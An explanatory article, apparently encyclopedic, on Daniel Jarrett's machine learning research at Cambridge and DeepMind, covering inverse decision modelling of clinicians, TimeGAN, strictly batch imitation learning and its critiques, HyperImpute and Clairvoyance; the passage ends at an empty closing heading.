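# Daniel Jarrett's research at Cambridge and Google DeepMind

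## Career, doctorate and collaborators

Daniel Jarrett is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Most of his work concerns sequences of decisions made with incomplete information. He took his doctorate at the University of Cambridge under Mihaela van der Schaar. There he mostly studied clinicians' decisions, using medical records, and helped to develop inverse decision modelling, a framework for describing how people decide, and TimeGAN, a system that generates artificial sequences of measurements. At DeepMind he has worked on how programs explore unfamiliar environments and on the use of language models in group decisions, including the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a whole discussion group might endorse.

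### Education and employment

Jarrett came to computer science from economics. On his personal web page, Jarrett (2023) lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Princeton University, a master's in computer science from Oxford, and spells in investment banking, economic research and software engineering. He has taught mathematical microeconomics at Princeton, artificial intelligence at Columbia University, and data software to new analysts at Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm.

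Jarrett did his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge, in van der Schaar's group. In his final year he was a research intern at DeepMind, where Corentin Tallec and Michal Valko hosted him in the Deep Reinforcement Learning team. He studied exploration and how programs turn raw input into useful features. He joined the company full time as a research scientist in April 2023, before finishing his doctorate. The university's repository dates his thesis to 1 February of that year, and he passed his viva, the oral examination, in July, according to the van der Schaar Lab's alumni page.

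According to the alumni page, Jarrett is currently a research scientist at DeepMind. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists him as a contributor to Gemini, Google's family of large language models. It lists more than 3,000 contributors in random order, without their teams or tasks, and their work ranged from model architecture to safety. Jarrett had therefore worked on Gemini by July 2025, but his role is unclear.

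### The thesis

In *Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Decision Support* (2023), Jarrett observes that machine learning is mostly used either to make a prediction and leave everything else to a person, or to automate the decision entirely. He identifies four kinds of problem between these extremes and gives each a formal statement, an algorithm and an experimental test.

In exploration, a program must learn about a new environment without guidance. Jarrett's answer is a form of curiosity that separates what the program could still learn from what is random. Interpretation means working out how someone makes decisions from records of their behaviour. Generation means producing artificial time series, such as a patient's successive measurements, that are realistic enough to be useful. Jarrett treats it as a kind of imitation, in which the program picks each next value as though copying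 a demonstrator. In mediation, a program stands between a person and a machine's decision, and weighs the consequences of a mistake now against what it could learn for later cases.

Each of these matches a conference paper. The work on exploration comes from *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023), which came out of the DeepMind internship. The work on interpretation comes from *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), which Jarrett wrote with van der Schaar and Alihan Hüyük, a fellow doctoral student. Hüyük also worked on the mediation paper, and Ioana Bica, another student of van der Schaar's, worked on the generation paper. Jarrett had co-authors on all four papers and is first author of each, sharing that place with Hüyük on *Inverse Decision Modeling*. The thesis is therefore a fair guide to the work he led.

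### Co-authors

Jarrett's page lists 20 conference papers from 2019 to 2023, eight of them from 2021. Van der Schaar co-wrote 19 and is always listed last, the usual position for a supervisor. The exception is *Curiosity in Hindsight*, which Jarrett wrote with Tallec, Valko and three other DeepMind researchers. Hüyük co-wrote eight of the 20 papers and Bica six, including two they both worked on, so at least one of them contributed to 12.

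Jarrett is first author of 13 papers, but he shares that position equally on eight of them: three with Hüyük, two with Bica, two with Jinsung Yoon and one with Bogdan Cebere. His name comes second on four of these eight, but the order does not reflect who contributed more. Credit for TimeGAN therefore belongs equally to Jarrett and Yoon, and credit for HyperImpute, a tool for filling gaps in data, belongs equally to Jarrett and Cebere.

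Most of these co-authors are machine learning researchers. A few are doctors, such as the intensive care specialist Ari Ercole, who worked on a software toolkit for medical time series. The four journal articles on Jarrett's list are closer to medical practice: a review of machine learning in radiation oncology, a method for predicting patients' survival, a study of clinical trajectories with the respiratory physician Andres Floto, and an article on health systems' response to COVID-19.

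Two other doctoral graduates of the lab work at DeepMind as research scientists. Bica finished her doctorate in 2022 and is also on the Gemini 2.5 list. Alexis Bellot finished in 2021 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia before joining DeepMind. Hüyük, Jarrett's most frequent co-author among his fellow students, stayed in academic research and went to Harvard. At DeepMind, Jarrett has worked with new collaborators, including Miruna Pîslar, with whom he shares first authorship of a 2023 workshop paper on language models that stand in for individual people in group decisions.

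### What the Cambridge group set out to do

Van der Schaar holds a Cambridge chair in machine learning, artificial intelligence and medicine. Her earlier expertise includes signal processing, communication networks and game theory, and the van der Schaar Lab now states its purpose as improving healthcare and medical knowledge. Jarrett contributed most to a strand of medical machine learning that studies doctors, whereas much of the field makes predictions about patients.

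The group calls this strand quantitative epistemology (epistemology is the study of knowledge). In the abstract of its *ICML 2021 IMLH workshop keynote* (2021), the van der Schaar Lab describes it as machine learning "aimed at understanding, supporting, and improving human decision-making". The models are meant to capture how people acquire information, which parts they attend to, what they come to believe and how they act. The researchers hope to use these models to find weaknesses in a person's decisions, such as a cognitive bias or a poor memory for past cases, and then to build software that supplies the information the person needs, including what might have happened under a different choice.

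In her talk *Quantitative Epistemology*, van der Schaar (2021) distinguished this work from research that aims to replace or outperform people. Her slides list six methods the group had developed, each addressing a different question about decision-makers: how timely their decisions are, what reward they seem to pursue, how much imagined alternatives matter to them, what they believe, how far their behaviour departs from an ideal, and how it changes over time. Jarrett is an author of five; others in the lab developed the method for inferring rewards. By this measure, he was one of the programme's main contributors.

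All six methods describe decisions. To improve those decisions, clinicians must also see the descriptions and change their practice. Van der Schaar offered a diagram of this feedback loop but no trial of it. The van der Schaar Lab's *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships* likewise presents a roadmap, in which software shows clinicians how it reaches its conclusions and models learn from and about clinicians. The lab calls this closing the loop, a phrase Jarrett took up in his thesis.

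### Learning from a doctor's decisions

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) treats making decisions from evidence as a problem of choosing which costly observations to collect and when to stop. For example, a doctor who suspects that a patient has a disease can either order another test or settle on a diagnosis. In her talk, van der Schaar used the example of an MRI scan for a patient who might have Alzheimer's disease.

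A doctor cannot see the disease, only test results, and so relies on a *belief*, the probabilities he or she assigns to the patient's possible states. Suppose the patient is either ill or healthy, the doctor starts at 50 per cent for each, and the test is right 85 times in 100. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing the result in that state, then rescales the two products so that they add up to one. After one positive result, the products are 0.5 × 0.85 for ill and 0.5 × 0.15 for healthy, so the probability of illness is 85 per cent. A second positive result raises it to 97 per cent, while a negative one would return it to 50.

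A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each situation. "Keep testing until one result leads the other by two, then diagnose" is a policy. Judging a policy requires a *reward*, a number that scores what happens. In one of van der Schaar's simulated examples, the decision-maker gains 10 points for a correct diagnosis, loses 36 for a wrong one and loses 1 for each further round of monitoring (here, one more test). If the probability of illness is p, a diagnosis of illness earns 10p − 36(1 − p) points on average, which is −13 at 50 per cent, 3.1 at 85 per cent and 8.6 at 97 per cent.

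At 85 per cent, further testing is worth about 6.9 points after deducting the points for the tests, because the doctor will probably soon be nearly certain. A doctor who looked only one step ahead would stop there and take 3.1 points. At 97 per cent the doctor should stop, because another test would add only about 0.7 points and deduct 1. With these numbers, the lead-of-two policy is the best possible, taking 2.7 tests on average and netting 5.9 points. *Reinforcement learning* is a way of finding such a policy by trial and error. The program treats many simulated patients and shifts towards the choices that bring the most reward over the whole case.

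Nobody can let a program practise on real patients, but hospitals have records of what doctors did. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar accordingly distinguish between a forward problem, working out what ideal behaviour would be, and an inverse problem, describing the behaviour that occurred. For example, the records might show a doctor who always tests until one result leads by three.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy that behaviour. In its simplest form, it is a classification task in which the policy predicts what the doctor did next from the results so far. The policy will also wait for a lead of three, whether or not that is wise, with no explanation of why. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) also object that programs that must process a long history of results usually use a neural network whose internal states mean nothing to a clinician.

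*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to explain behaviour by assuming it is optimal and inferring the reward that would make it so. If a correct diagnosis still earns 10 points and each test still loses 1, then a lead of three is the best policy when the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is between about 53 and 315 points. This doctor seems to dread a misdiagnosis more than the original penalty of 36 points would suggest, but it is hard to tell how much more, since any penalty in that range leads to the same behaviour.

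A worse difficulty is that the inference assumes the doctor reads the evidence correctly. Hüyük and colleagues object to inverse reinforcement learning partly because it usually assumes that people hold unbiased beliefs and choose optimally, and real people may do neither. Suppose the doctor wrongly thinks the test is right only 75% of the time. Even with the original penalty of 36, the best policy given that belief is to wait for a lead of three, so a doctor who distrusts the test would leave the same records as one who dreads error. A hospital that wanted fewer tests would need to know which it was dealing with, because showing the doctor the test's true accuracy would help only if the cause was distrust.

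## Inferring how people decide from what they do

A doctor who fears making a mistake and one who distrusts a test can leave the same records. Jarrett's 2020 and 2021 papers handle this problem in different ways. *Inverse Active Sensing* assumes that the doctor reads the evidence correctly and infers what the doctor values. *Explaining by Imitating* infers what the doctor believes and leaves values out. *Inverse Decision Modeling* is more general and lets the investigator choose what to hold fixed and infer the rest.

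### Values or beliefs

In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar score a course of testing by the harm of a wrong diagnosis, the harm of failing to reach one before the patient deteriorates, and the cost of the tests. The inverse problem is to find the weights on these losses that best explain the recorded testing. The time of deterioration is random and depends on both the disease and the test, since an invasive test may itself cause a complication. A doctor can therefore learn about the disease just by waiting. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and before the next result one causes a crisis in 30 per cent of patients and the other in 10 per cent. If no crisis comes, the probability of the more dangerous disease falls from 50 to about 44 per cent, before anyone has looked at the result. The model makes this calculation perfectly. Jarrett and van der Schaar doubt that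 real doctors do, and offer the model only as a compact description of how doctors behave.

Hüyük and colleagues developed INTERPOLE, a method that describes a doctor's decisions without a reward function. It estimates how each test result changes the doctor's beliefs, correctly or not, and assigns every action a point in the space of possible beliefs. The closer the doctor's current belief is to an action's point, the more likely the doctor is to take that action. In one simulation, the doctor underestimated how often the test missed the disease, and declared patients healthy at about 90 per cent confidence. INTERPOLE recovered that threshold, while a method that first estimated the test's true accuracy put it at about 70 per cent. In real Alzheimer's records, the researchers found that 6.5 per cent of patients had apparently received a late diagnosis, and that 19 per cent of MRI scans may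 have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians they surveyed preferred a chart of changing beliefs to the raw history, and seven preferred INTERPOLE's description of a policy to a reward function. The survey supports the claim that clinicians can understand the output, but it cannot show that the doctors in the records held the inferred beliefs, which nobody had measured.

### Planners and inverse planners

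Jarrett and colleagues put both approaches into one framework. A *planner*, F, is a function that turns a list of parameters, θ, into behaviour, defined as the probability of every possible sequence of observations and actions. The parameters might include the reward, how much the future counts, and how accurate the decision-maker believes the test is. Inside F, one rule turns observations into beliefs and another turns beliefs into actions, and either can be faulty.

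An *inverse planner*, G, infers parameters from behaviour. The investigator divides θ into a normative part, θ_norm, which is fixed as the ideal, and a descriptive part, θ_desc, which is inferred from the records. F generates the behaviour that results from each candidate value of θ_desc, and G picks the candidate whose behaviour best matches the records. Putting that candidate back into F gives the *inverse decision model*, which is the closest imitation of the doctor that the chosen parameters can express.

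Many existing methods are special cases of this framework. If θ_desc contains only the reward, and everything else is set to its perfectly rational value, G performs inverse reinforcement learning. If θ_desc contains the internal weights of a neural network, G performs ordinary imitation learning. An investigator can also do the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, fixing the reward and inferring the decision-maker's shortcomings. Jarrett and colleagues argue that this often suits medicine better, because an investigator can usually state roughly what correct and incorrect diagnoses are worth. The investigator can then infer how far a doctor falls short of pursuing those values.

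### Flexibility, optimism and adaptivity

The paper's worked example is *inverse bounded rational control*. Its decision-maker seeks reward but faces penalties for departing from default actions, for departing from a neutral view of the world, and for surprise when beliefs change. The numbers α, β and η set the sizes of these penalties.

In the simulated diagnosis, half of the patients are ill and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. The scoring is the same as in the earlier example (10 points for a correct diagnosis, −36 for a wrong one and −1 for each test), except that points earned one step later count for 5 per cent less. For a doctor who knows the test's accuracy, the probability of illness is 0.70 after one positive result, 0.84 after two and 0.93 after three. After two positives, diagnosing illness is worth 2.9 points on average, while testing again and then acting optimally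 is worth 3.2. After three, diagnosing is worth 6.6 and testing again only 5.4. A perfectly rational doctor therefore waits for the third positive, although diagnosing after two is only slightly worse.

The boundedly rational doctor chooses at random, with probabilities

π*(u|z) ∝ π̃(u) · exp(Q*(z,u)/α)

Here u is an action and z is the doctor's current belief. The default probability of the action, π̃(u), might come from a clinical guideline, and Q*(z,u) is the value of taking the action now and then continuing as well as the doctor can. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one.

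The quantity 1/α is *flexibility*, the readiness to leave the default when something else is worth more. Suppose the default gives equal weight to testing, diagnosing illness and declaring the patient healthy, and the belief stands at 0.84. With α at 0.00001, the doctor practically always takes the third test. With α at 0.5, the doctor takes it about 68 per cent of the time and otherwise diagnoses illness. With α at 10, the split is about 50 to 48, and the doctor declares this probably ill patient healthy 2 per cent of the time. (These figures use the perfectly rational values for Q*. The full model also lowers the value of waiting for a doctor who is likely to blunder later.)

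*Optimism*, 1/β, works on beliefs in a similar way. The doctor considers several accounts of the world, such as "the test is 70 per cent accurate" and "the test is 80 per cent accurate". The model multiplies each account's neutral weight by exp(K*/β), where K* is how well things would go if that account were true. When 1/β is close to zero, the weights stay nearly neutral. When it is large and positive, the doctor leans towards convenient accounts, and when it is negative, towards inconvenient ones. An accurate test is convenient, so an optimist overrates tests. A doctor who took this test to be 80 per cent accurate would reach 0.94 after two positive results, which is more confidence than three justify.

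*Adaptivity*, 1/η, measures how freely beliefs change. If η is large and positive, a doctor is averse to surprises, and every further test could bring another. The doctor may read two positive results correctly, arrive at a belief of 0.84, and make the diagnosis anyway to avoid having to revise that belief.

### Telling two biases apart

Jarrett and colleagues simulated an optimist (β = 1.25, η = 0.001) and a doctor with rigid beliefs (β = 1,000, η = 75). Neither knew the test's exact accuracy, and each started with a range of possible values around the true one. Both tended to diagnose illness after two positive results, one because they overreacted to the evidence and the other because they had a lower threshold for stopping.

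The researchers first applied inverse reinforcement learning, which could explain behaviour only through the reward and so made both doctors appear to mind mistakes less than they should. The estimated ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one was −2.70 for the optimist and −2.60 for the rigid doctor, each with a margin of about 0.3. The true ratio was −3.60 for both. A hospital could not tell from these estimates that the two doctors needed different help. Inverse bounded rational control, with the reward fixed at its true value, assigned the two doctors clearly different values of β and η.

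The comparison was set up in a way that favours the new method, because the researchers fitted the same model that had generated the behaviour and supplied the correct reward, which inverse reinforcement learning had to guess. The two simulated doctors must also have differed slightly in how often they chose each action at each stage, because G uses only behaviour and could not otherwise have distinguished them, however many records it had. The experiment shows that the parameters can be recovered when the model is right, but the model may not be right for real clinicians.

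### The Alzheimer's records

The researchers took real decisions from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, the same study that Hüyük and colleagues had used. It covers 1,737 patients with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia, seen every six months. After the researchers removed visits without a cognitive rating and cut each history at the first missed visit, 1,626 patients remained, typically with three consecutive visits each. The decision was whether to order an MRI scan. The researchers deducted 1 point for each scan and awarded 2.5 points once the clinician's belief in any one condition passed 90 per cent.

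They then estimated β for all patients and for three groups at higher risk, including carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. A larger β means less optimism. The last column of the table converts β into the extra weight the clinician gives to an account of the world for each point by which it improves the outlook.

| Patients | β | Extra weight per point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
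| ApoE4 carriers | 601.74 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

Clinicians seemed somewhat optimistic overall but almost exactly neutral about patients in each higher-risk group. Jarrett and colleagues note that this agrees with medical knowledge, since age, sex and ApoE4 all affect the course of the disease, and a doctor might well take more care with such patients.

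The ranking within the table means little, because a β of 600 and a β of 2,000 both describe a clinician with practically no bias. The finding depends on the contrast with 3.86. The paper gives no margins of error for any of the four values, and no estimates for men, non-carriers or younger patients, who would be the natural comparison. The points were also the same for everyone, so if clinicians reasonably thought certainty was worth more for an ApoE4 carrier, that would have appeared in the model as a difference in bias. The timing of scans in a research study may also depend as much on the study's schedule as on anyone's judgement.

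The researchers checked that their readable model predicted the scans about as well as less readable ones. Its calibration error was 0.16, against 0.17 to 0.24 for five alternatives. On a second measure, which rewards finding the visits with scans without raising false alarms, it scored 0.77 against 0.78 to 0.81, a difference within the noise. A model that failed this check would not be worth interpreting, but passing it is weaker evidence that the interpretation is right, because different accounts of how a doctor decides can predict the same scans.

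### Can behaviour reveal both goals and biases?

Behaviour alone cannot, in general, reveal both what a person wants and how they decide, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, meaning all of a person's rationality and irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the behaviour.

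Suppose a doctor always diagnoses an illness after two positive tests. The doctor may want correct diagnoses but stop testing too soon, or may have no goal and just follow a routine. Diagnosing after two positives may itself be the goal, which the doctor achieves every time. The doctor may even want wrong diagnoses and be very bad at getting them. All four explanations fit the records perfectly. Researchers can reduce the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning by observing a person in many different environments, but that won't necessarily help here.

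Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The routine-follower and the doctor who always succeeds are among the simplest explanations, because they require little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation, with sensible goals and a catalogue of human failings, needs a longer program. Reversing both its goals and its planner gives the doctor who wants wrong diagnoses, and adds almost no length. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language. A contrived language could make any explanation short, and no one has settled what counts as reasonable. They conclude that the investigator must assume something about goals or rationality that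 observation cannot supply.

Jarrett and colleagues cite and accept this result. They reply that θ_norm is such an addition, and that it need not go as far as assuming perfect rationality. The investigator chooses the fixed values, and they offer the inferred ones only as an "as-if" interpretation, meaning that the doctor behaves *as if* optimistic to this degree, whatever the doctor is actually thinking.

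The reply does avoid the theorem, which applies when nothing is assumed about the planner. But every measured bias then depends on the reward the investigator picked. In the simulated diagnosis, a perfectly rational doctor who set the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 27 points would also stop after two positives, as would one who set it anywhere between about 11 and 32. An investigator who had fixed the penalty at 36 would find the doctor with the 27-point penalty biased, while inverse reinforcement learning, which misjudged the two simulated doctors, would judge this one correctly.

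Jarrett and colleagues warn against choosing the fixed values carelessly, and leave open how far the remaining parameters can be identified once those are set. An as-if reading may still be enough for auditing a clinic against an agreed standard, which measures how far practice departs from it, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the real cause of the shortfall.

### Changing habits and correcting mistakes

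These models also assume that a doctor's way of deciding stays the same, although medical practice changes. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a method that aims to infer how decision-making changes over time. A contextual bandit is a series of separate decisions in which someone sees the details of each case, acts, and learns from the outcome. The researchers study how donated livers were matched to patients on a waiting list, using American records from 1995 to 2020. The records show who received each organ, but not how doctors judged the results. The method infers how much weight doctors gave at each moment to eight features, including age, blood-group mismatch and dialysis. One version assumes that doctors learn by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that the weights change smoothly. A health authority could use the output to see whether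 a new guideline had made doctors attend to the features it promoted. The researchers also tested the method on simulated decision-makers, including one who learns and then partly forgets. The model attributes changes in practice to changing knowledge, so a shift in doctors' priorities would look like learning.

In *Online Decision Mediation*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) design a program to correct a junior clinician's mistakes with help from a senior one. For each patient, the program can accept the junior's diagnosis, replace it with its own, or ask the senior clinician. Asking is penalised more heavily than replacing, but the program learns the right answer only by asking, so if it never asked, it would keep making the same errors. It has no separate training period, so mistakes count from the first patient. Jarrett and colleagues report consistent improvements over comparable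 methods on several real datasets. They treat all mistakes as equally serious and the senior clinician's answer as correct.

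## Methods for fixed and incomplete medical records

Online decision mediation needs a senior clinician to answer questions as patients arrive, but researchers more often have only old records. Privacy rules limit who may see these records, many entries are blank, and nobody can go back and try a different treatment on the patients. Between 2019 and 2022, Jarrett helped develop four tools for working with such records. TimeGAN produces artificial records that might stand in for real ones, and energy-based distribution matching learns a policy from records alone. HyperImpute fills in blanks, and Clairvoyance connects the steps of an analysis.

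### TimeGAN

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and a discriminator learns to distinguish that data from real data. The generator learns little from the discriminator's "real" or "fake" labels about how one measurement should follow another. In *Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar therefore also trained the generator to predict the next step of real sequences.

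TimeGAN takes in sequences of measurements, along with fixed facts such as a patient's sex, and produces new sequences of the same form. It has four networks. The embedding network compresses the measurements at each moment into a short code, and the recovery network turns codes back into measurements. The generator produces artificial codes one step at a time, and the discriminator classifies codes as real or artificial. Working with codes simplifies the task because a few underlying changes often drive many measurements. When a patient goes into shock, for example, blood pressure falls and heart rate rises.

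Three losses, or measures of error, guide the training:

- The *reconstruction loss* is the squared difference between the original measurements and those the recovery network restores.
- The *unsupervised loss* measures the contest between the generator and the discriminator.
- The *supervised loss* is the squared distance between a real code and the generator's prediction of it from the real code one step earlier.

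The embedding network also trains on the supervised loss, so it learns codes that make the next step easier to predict. After training, the generator runs on its own output, and the recovery network converts the resulting codes into an artificial record.

To test the artificial sequences, Yoon and colleagues trained a new classifier to tell them from real ones. They also trained a forecasting model on artificial data and measured its errors on real data. The paper describes the classifier's score as a classification error, but 0 is the best result and 0.5 the worst, so it must be the distance from the 50 per cent accuracy of random guessing. The table converts this score to accuracy, where 50 per cent is ideal. "Best rival" means the best of six other generators on a given measure.

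| Data | Classifier accuracy: TimeGAN | Classifier accuracy: best rival | Forecast error: TimeGAN | Forecast error: best rival | Forecast error: real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated waves | 51% | 52% | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Google share prices | 60% | 70% | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Household energy use | 74% | 84% | 0.273 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
| Lung cancer events | 66% | 86% | 0.303 | 0.310 | 0.293 |

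TimeGAN's sequences were harder to detect, although the classifier still detected many of them. The forecasting test showed smaller differences between the generators. On share prices, one rival matched TimeGAN's forecast error even though the classifier detected the rival's sequences 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The classifier's accuracy on share prices rose from 60 to 76 per cent without the embedding and recovery networks, and to about 65 per cent without the supervised loss. In a separate simulation, TimeGAN barely beat its closest rival when successive values were weakly related but led clearly when they were strongly related, as one would expect if learning real transitions helps.

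Neither test measures privacy. A generator that copied its training records would do extremely well on both, and would expose every patient in them. Yoon and colleagues left it to future work to add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. Without it, a hospital cannot assume that TimeGAN's output is safe to publish.

The six methods TimeGAN was compared with all date from 2019 or earlier. Researchers have since developed diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps. TimeGAN's 2019 results therefore do not show that it can compete with the generators of 2025 and 2026. Jarrett had also changed approach by 2021, when he, Bica and van der Schaar published the imitation-based generator that became part of his thesis.

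### Energy-based distribution matching

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the doctor's next action. When the policy is used, one unusual decision may put a patient in a condition that the doctor's patients rarely reached, so the records contain few examples of how to treat it. Other forms of imitation learning correct for this by trying the policy out, which is impossible with a fixed set of records.

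Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, proposed training the policy and a model of the patients' conditions together. A single network gives each action a in each condition, or state, s a score f(s)[a]. Two formulas use these scores:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s)[a]) / Σ_b exp(f(s)[b])

ρ(s) ∝ Σ_a exp(f(s)[a])

The first gives the policy, π, by dividing one action's exponentiated score by the total for all actions. The second uses that total, which behavioural cloning ignores, to measure how common the state is. Suppose the exponentiated scores for ventilating a patient and waiting are 3 and 1 in one state, and 6 and 2 in another. The policy ventilates 75 per cent of patients in both states, but the model treats the second state as twice as common because its total is 8 rather than 4.

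In each round of training, the program draws a batch of recorded states and actions. It also generates states from its own model by starting with random or previously generated states and repeatedly nudging them, with some added noise, towards higher modelled probability. It then adjusts the network to make the doctors' actions more likely, as ordinary behavioural cloning does, and to make recorded states more probable than generated ones.

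The researchers tested the method on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a rocket, using one to 15 demonstrations. It matched or beat four alternatives, with the largest gains when there were few demonstrations. They also used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, to predict doctors' daily decisions about antibiotics and ventilators. With four possible combinations of treatment, the method agreed with the doctor's decision 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for behavioural cloning and 70.7 per cent for the best alternative.

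The hospital result is weak evidence that the method achieves its main purpose. The test compared the policy's choices with doctors' choices in states that the doctors' patients had reached, so it could not show what happens when the policy's own decisions lead to new states. Only the simulated tasks tested that. Agreement with doctors also does not necessarily mean that patients would benefit.

### The dispute over modelled states

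The states a policy leads to depend on how patients respond to treatment, and neither formula contains any information about that. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, the conference that published the paper, objected that the draft wrongly equated the modelled states with those the policy would actually reach. The meta-review, the summary that accompanied the conference's decision, made acceptance conditional on correcting the error. In the published version, Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the policy and the modelled states are linked only by sharing a network, and call this "the price we pay".

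Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also argued, in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, that adding the same amount to every action's score in one state leaves the policy unchanged. Patients would therefore end up in the same states as before, but the model's estimate of how common each state is can change completely. In the ventilator example, one could double the second state's total again without changing any decision.

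Their second objection is that the extra training goal can make the imitation worse. They construct a small model with a single parameter, θ. At θ = 1 it copies the expert exactly, choosing a certain action 73 per cent of the time in one state and 62 per cent in a second. If all the records come from the second state, behavioural cloning with unlimited data finds θ = 1. The combined goal instead leads to a θ of about −0.39, at which the imitator chooses the action only 45 per cent of the time in the second state.

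The example proves that the method can fail where behavioural cloning succeeds. But the tiny model cannot change a state's total without also changing the policy, whereas a large neural network usually can. The harm the second goal does in practice therefore depends on the network. Swamy and colleagues report that Jarrett and his co-authors replied with a blog post accepting that the paper's notation was at fault, which answers only the first objection.

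If the modelled states are not the policy's own, the gains might instead come from an effect like multitask learning, to which Jarrett and colleagues compare their method. In multitask learning, a network learns more useful features by doing two related jobs at once, which would fit the larger gains with few demonstrations. The critical reviewer suspected that the network used for behavioural cloning was too complex for so little data, and that a simpler one would have done better. The researchers replied that earlier studies had also used the same network for every method. The meta-reviewer had also asked for a comparison with a method that first learns a model of how the environment responds and then tests policies inside it, but none of the four published alternatives does this.

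Other researchers have adapted the idea or proposed alternatives. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) uses the combined training goal for demonstrators whose aims change over time. *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) avoids matching state distributions and reports results as good as or much better than other leading methods on simulated control tasks. Its method also handles continuous actions, such as dose size, whereas the 2020 method can only choose from a list.

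### HyperImpute

Filling in missing values is called imputation. In the long-established iterative approach, a program predicts each column of a table from the others and repeats the process until the predictions stop changing much. This approach requires someone to choose a suitable model for every column, and many researchers have turned to neural networks that learn the whole table at once. *HyperImpute* (Jarrett, Cebere and colleagues, 2022) keeps the iterative approach and automates the choice of models.

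Suppose three patients in a large three-column table each lack one value. The program first fills each gap with its column's average. The invented figures below show those averages and the values after one pass.

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 → 38 | 118 | 4.9 |
| B | 71 | 130 → 146 | 7.8 |
| C | 66 | 151 | 5.6 → 7.1 |

The program starts with age. Using every patient whose age is on record, it tries several kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks, and keeps the one that best predicts age from blood pressure and blood sugar. That model estimates patient A's age as 38. The program then repeats the search for blood pressure. Patient A's blood pressure is known, so the program uses A's record to train this model, with an age of 38 instead of 55. The new model estimates patient B's blood pressure as 146, and the program uses that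 value to train the model for blood sugar. On the next pass, the program revises all three values and may choose different models. In the researchers' tests, the values generally settled within four passes.

Searching one column at a time also saves work. With ten candidate models and three columns, there are 1,000 possible combinations, and testing them all would mean running the whole filling-in process for each one. HyperImpute instead tests ten candidates per column, or 30 in a pass.

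The researchers took 12 public datasets, hid 30 per cent of the values and compared the imputed values with the true ones. HyperImpute beat every alternative on 10 of the 12, both in the accuracy of individual values and in how closely their overall spread matched the original. Its average error was 18 per cent lower than that of the best conventional iterative method. Less than half of that gain came from giving each column its own model, since the error rose by only about 4 per cent when the program automatically chose one model for the whole table. The advantage over other methods was clearest in tables with more than five columns.

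HyperImpute assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on values that are present. Medical records can easily violate this assumption. If doctors skip a blood test because a patient looks well, and don't record why, the missing results will tend to be healthier than the recorded ones, and a model trained on the recorded results will overestimate risk. The researchers included such cases in their simulations but did not design the method for them. HyperImpute also fills each gap with a single best guess, so later analyses may treat guesses as measurements. The researchers left the usual remedy, producing several plausible versions of the table, to future work.

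### Clairvoyance

A method for filling gaps in records may perform well on its own and still make the final prediction worse. Jarrett, Yoon and colleagues (2021) built *Clairvoyance*, a software toolkit that lets researchers test all the steps of an analysis together. It loads the records, fills gaps, selects useful measurements, trains a model, estimates the model's uncertainty and helps explain its output. Researchers can replace one step while holding the others fixed, or let the software search for a good combination. It can also choose different models for different points in a patient's history.

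The toolkit predicts what will happen to a patient, estimates what a treatment would change, and identifies which measurements are worth taking. The researchers demonstrated it on records from about 5,800 people with cystic fibrosis, 6,300 patients on general wards and 23,100 in intensive care.

The main score for predictions is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. In predicting which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within four hours, choosing models over time scored 0.917, against 0.901 for the best single model. In predicting which ward patients would be admitted to intensive care, the software scored 0.725 when it chose which half of the measurements to take, against 0.677 for a random half.

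The treatment example was about whether antibiotics could keep patients off a ventilator. The best scores were 0.871 for predictions one day ahead and 0.771 for three days ahead. But records show only what followed the treatment each patient received, so these scores cannot confirm what would have happened under a different treatment. The researchers left data cleaning, fairness and privacy outside the toolkit's scope, so a hospital would have to deal with all three before using it.

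The van der Schaar Lab still lists Clairvoyance on its *Software* page, but describes a newer library, TemporAI, as building on it. The lab had also begun a second version of Clairvoyance, but is retiring it and asks users to switch to TemporAI, according to a notice reproduced on the *clairvoyance2* page of Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *TemporAI* page lists that library as an early test version and shows no code changes in the year before the last check. Anyone adopting Clairvoyance today will probably have to maintain it themselves.

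### Use outside the papers

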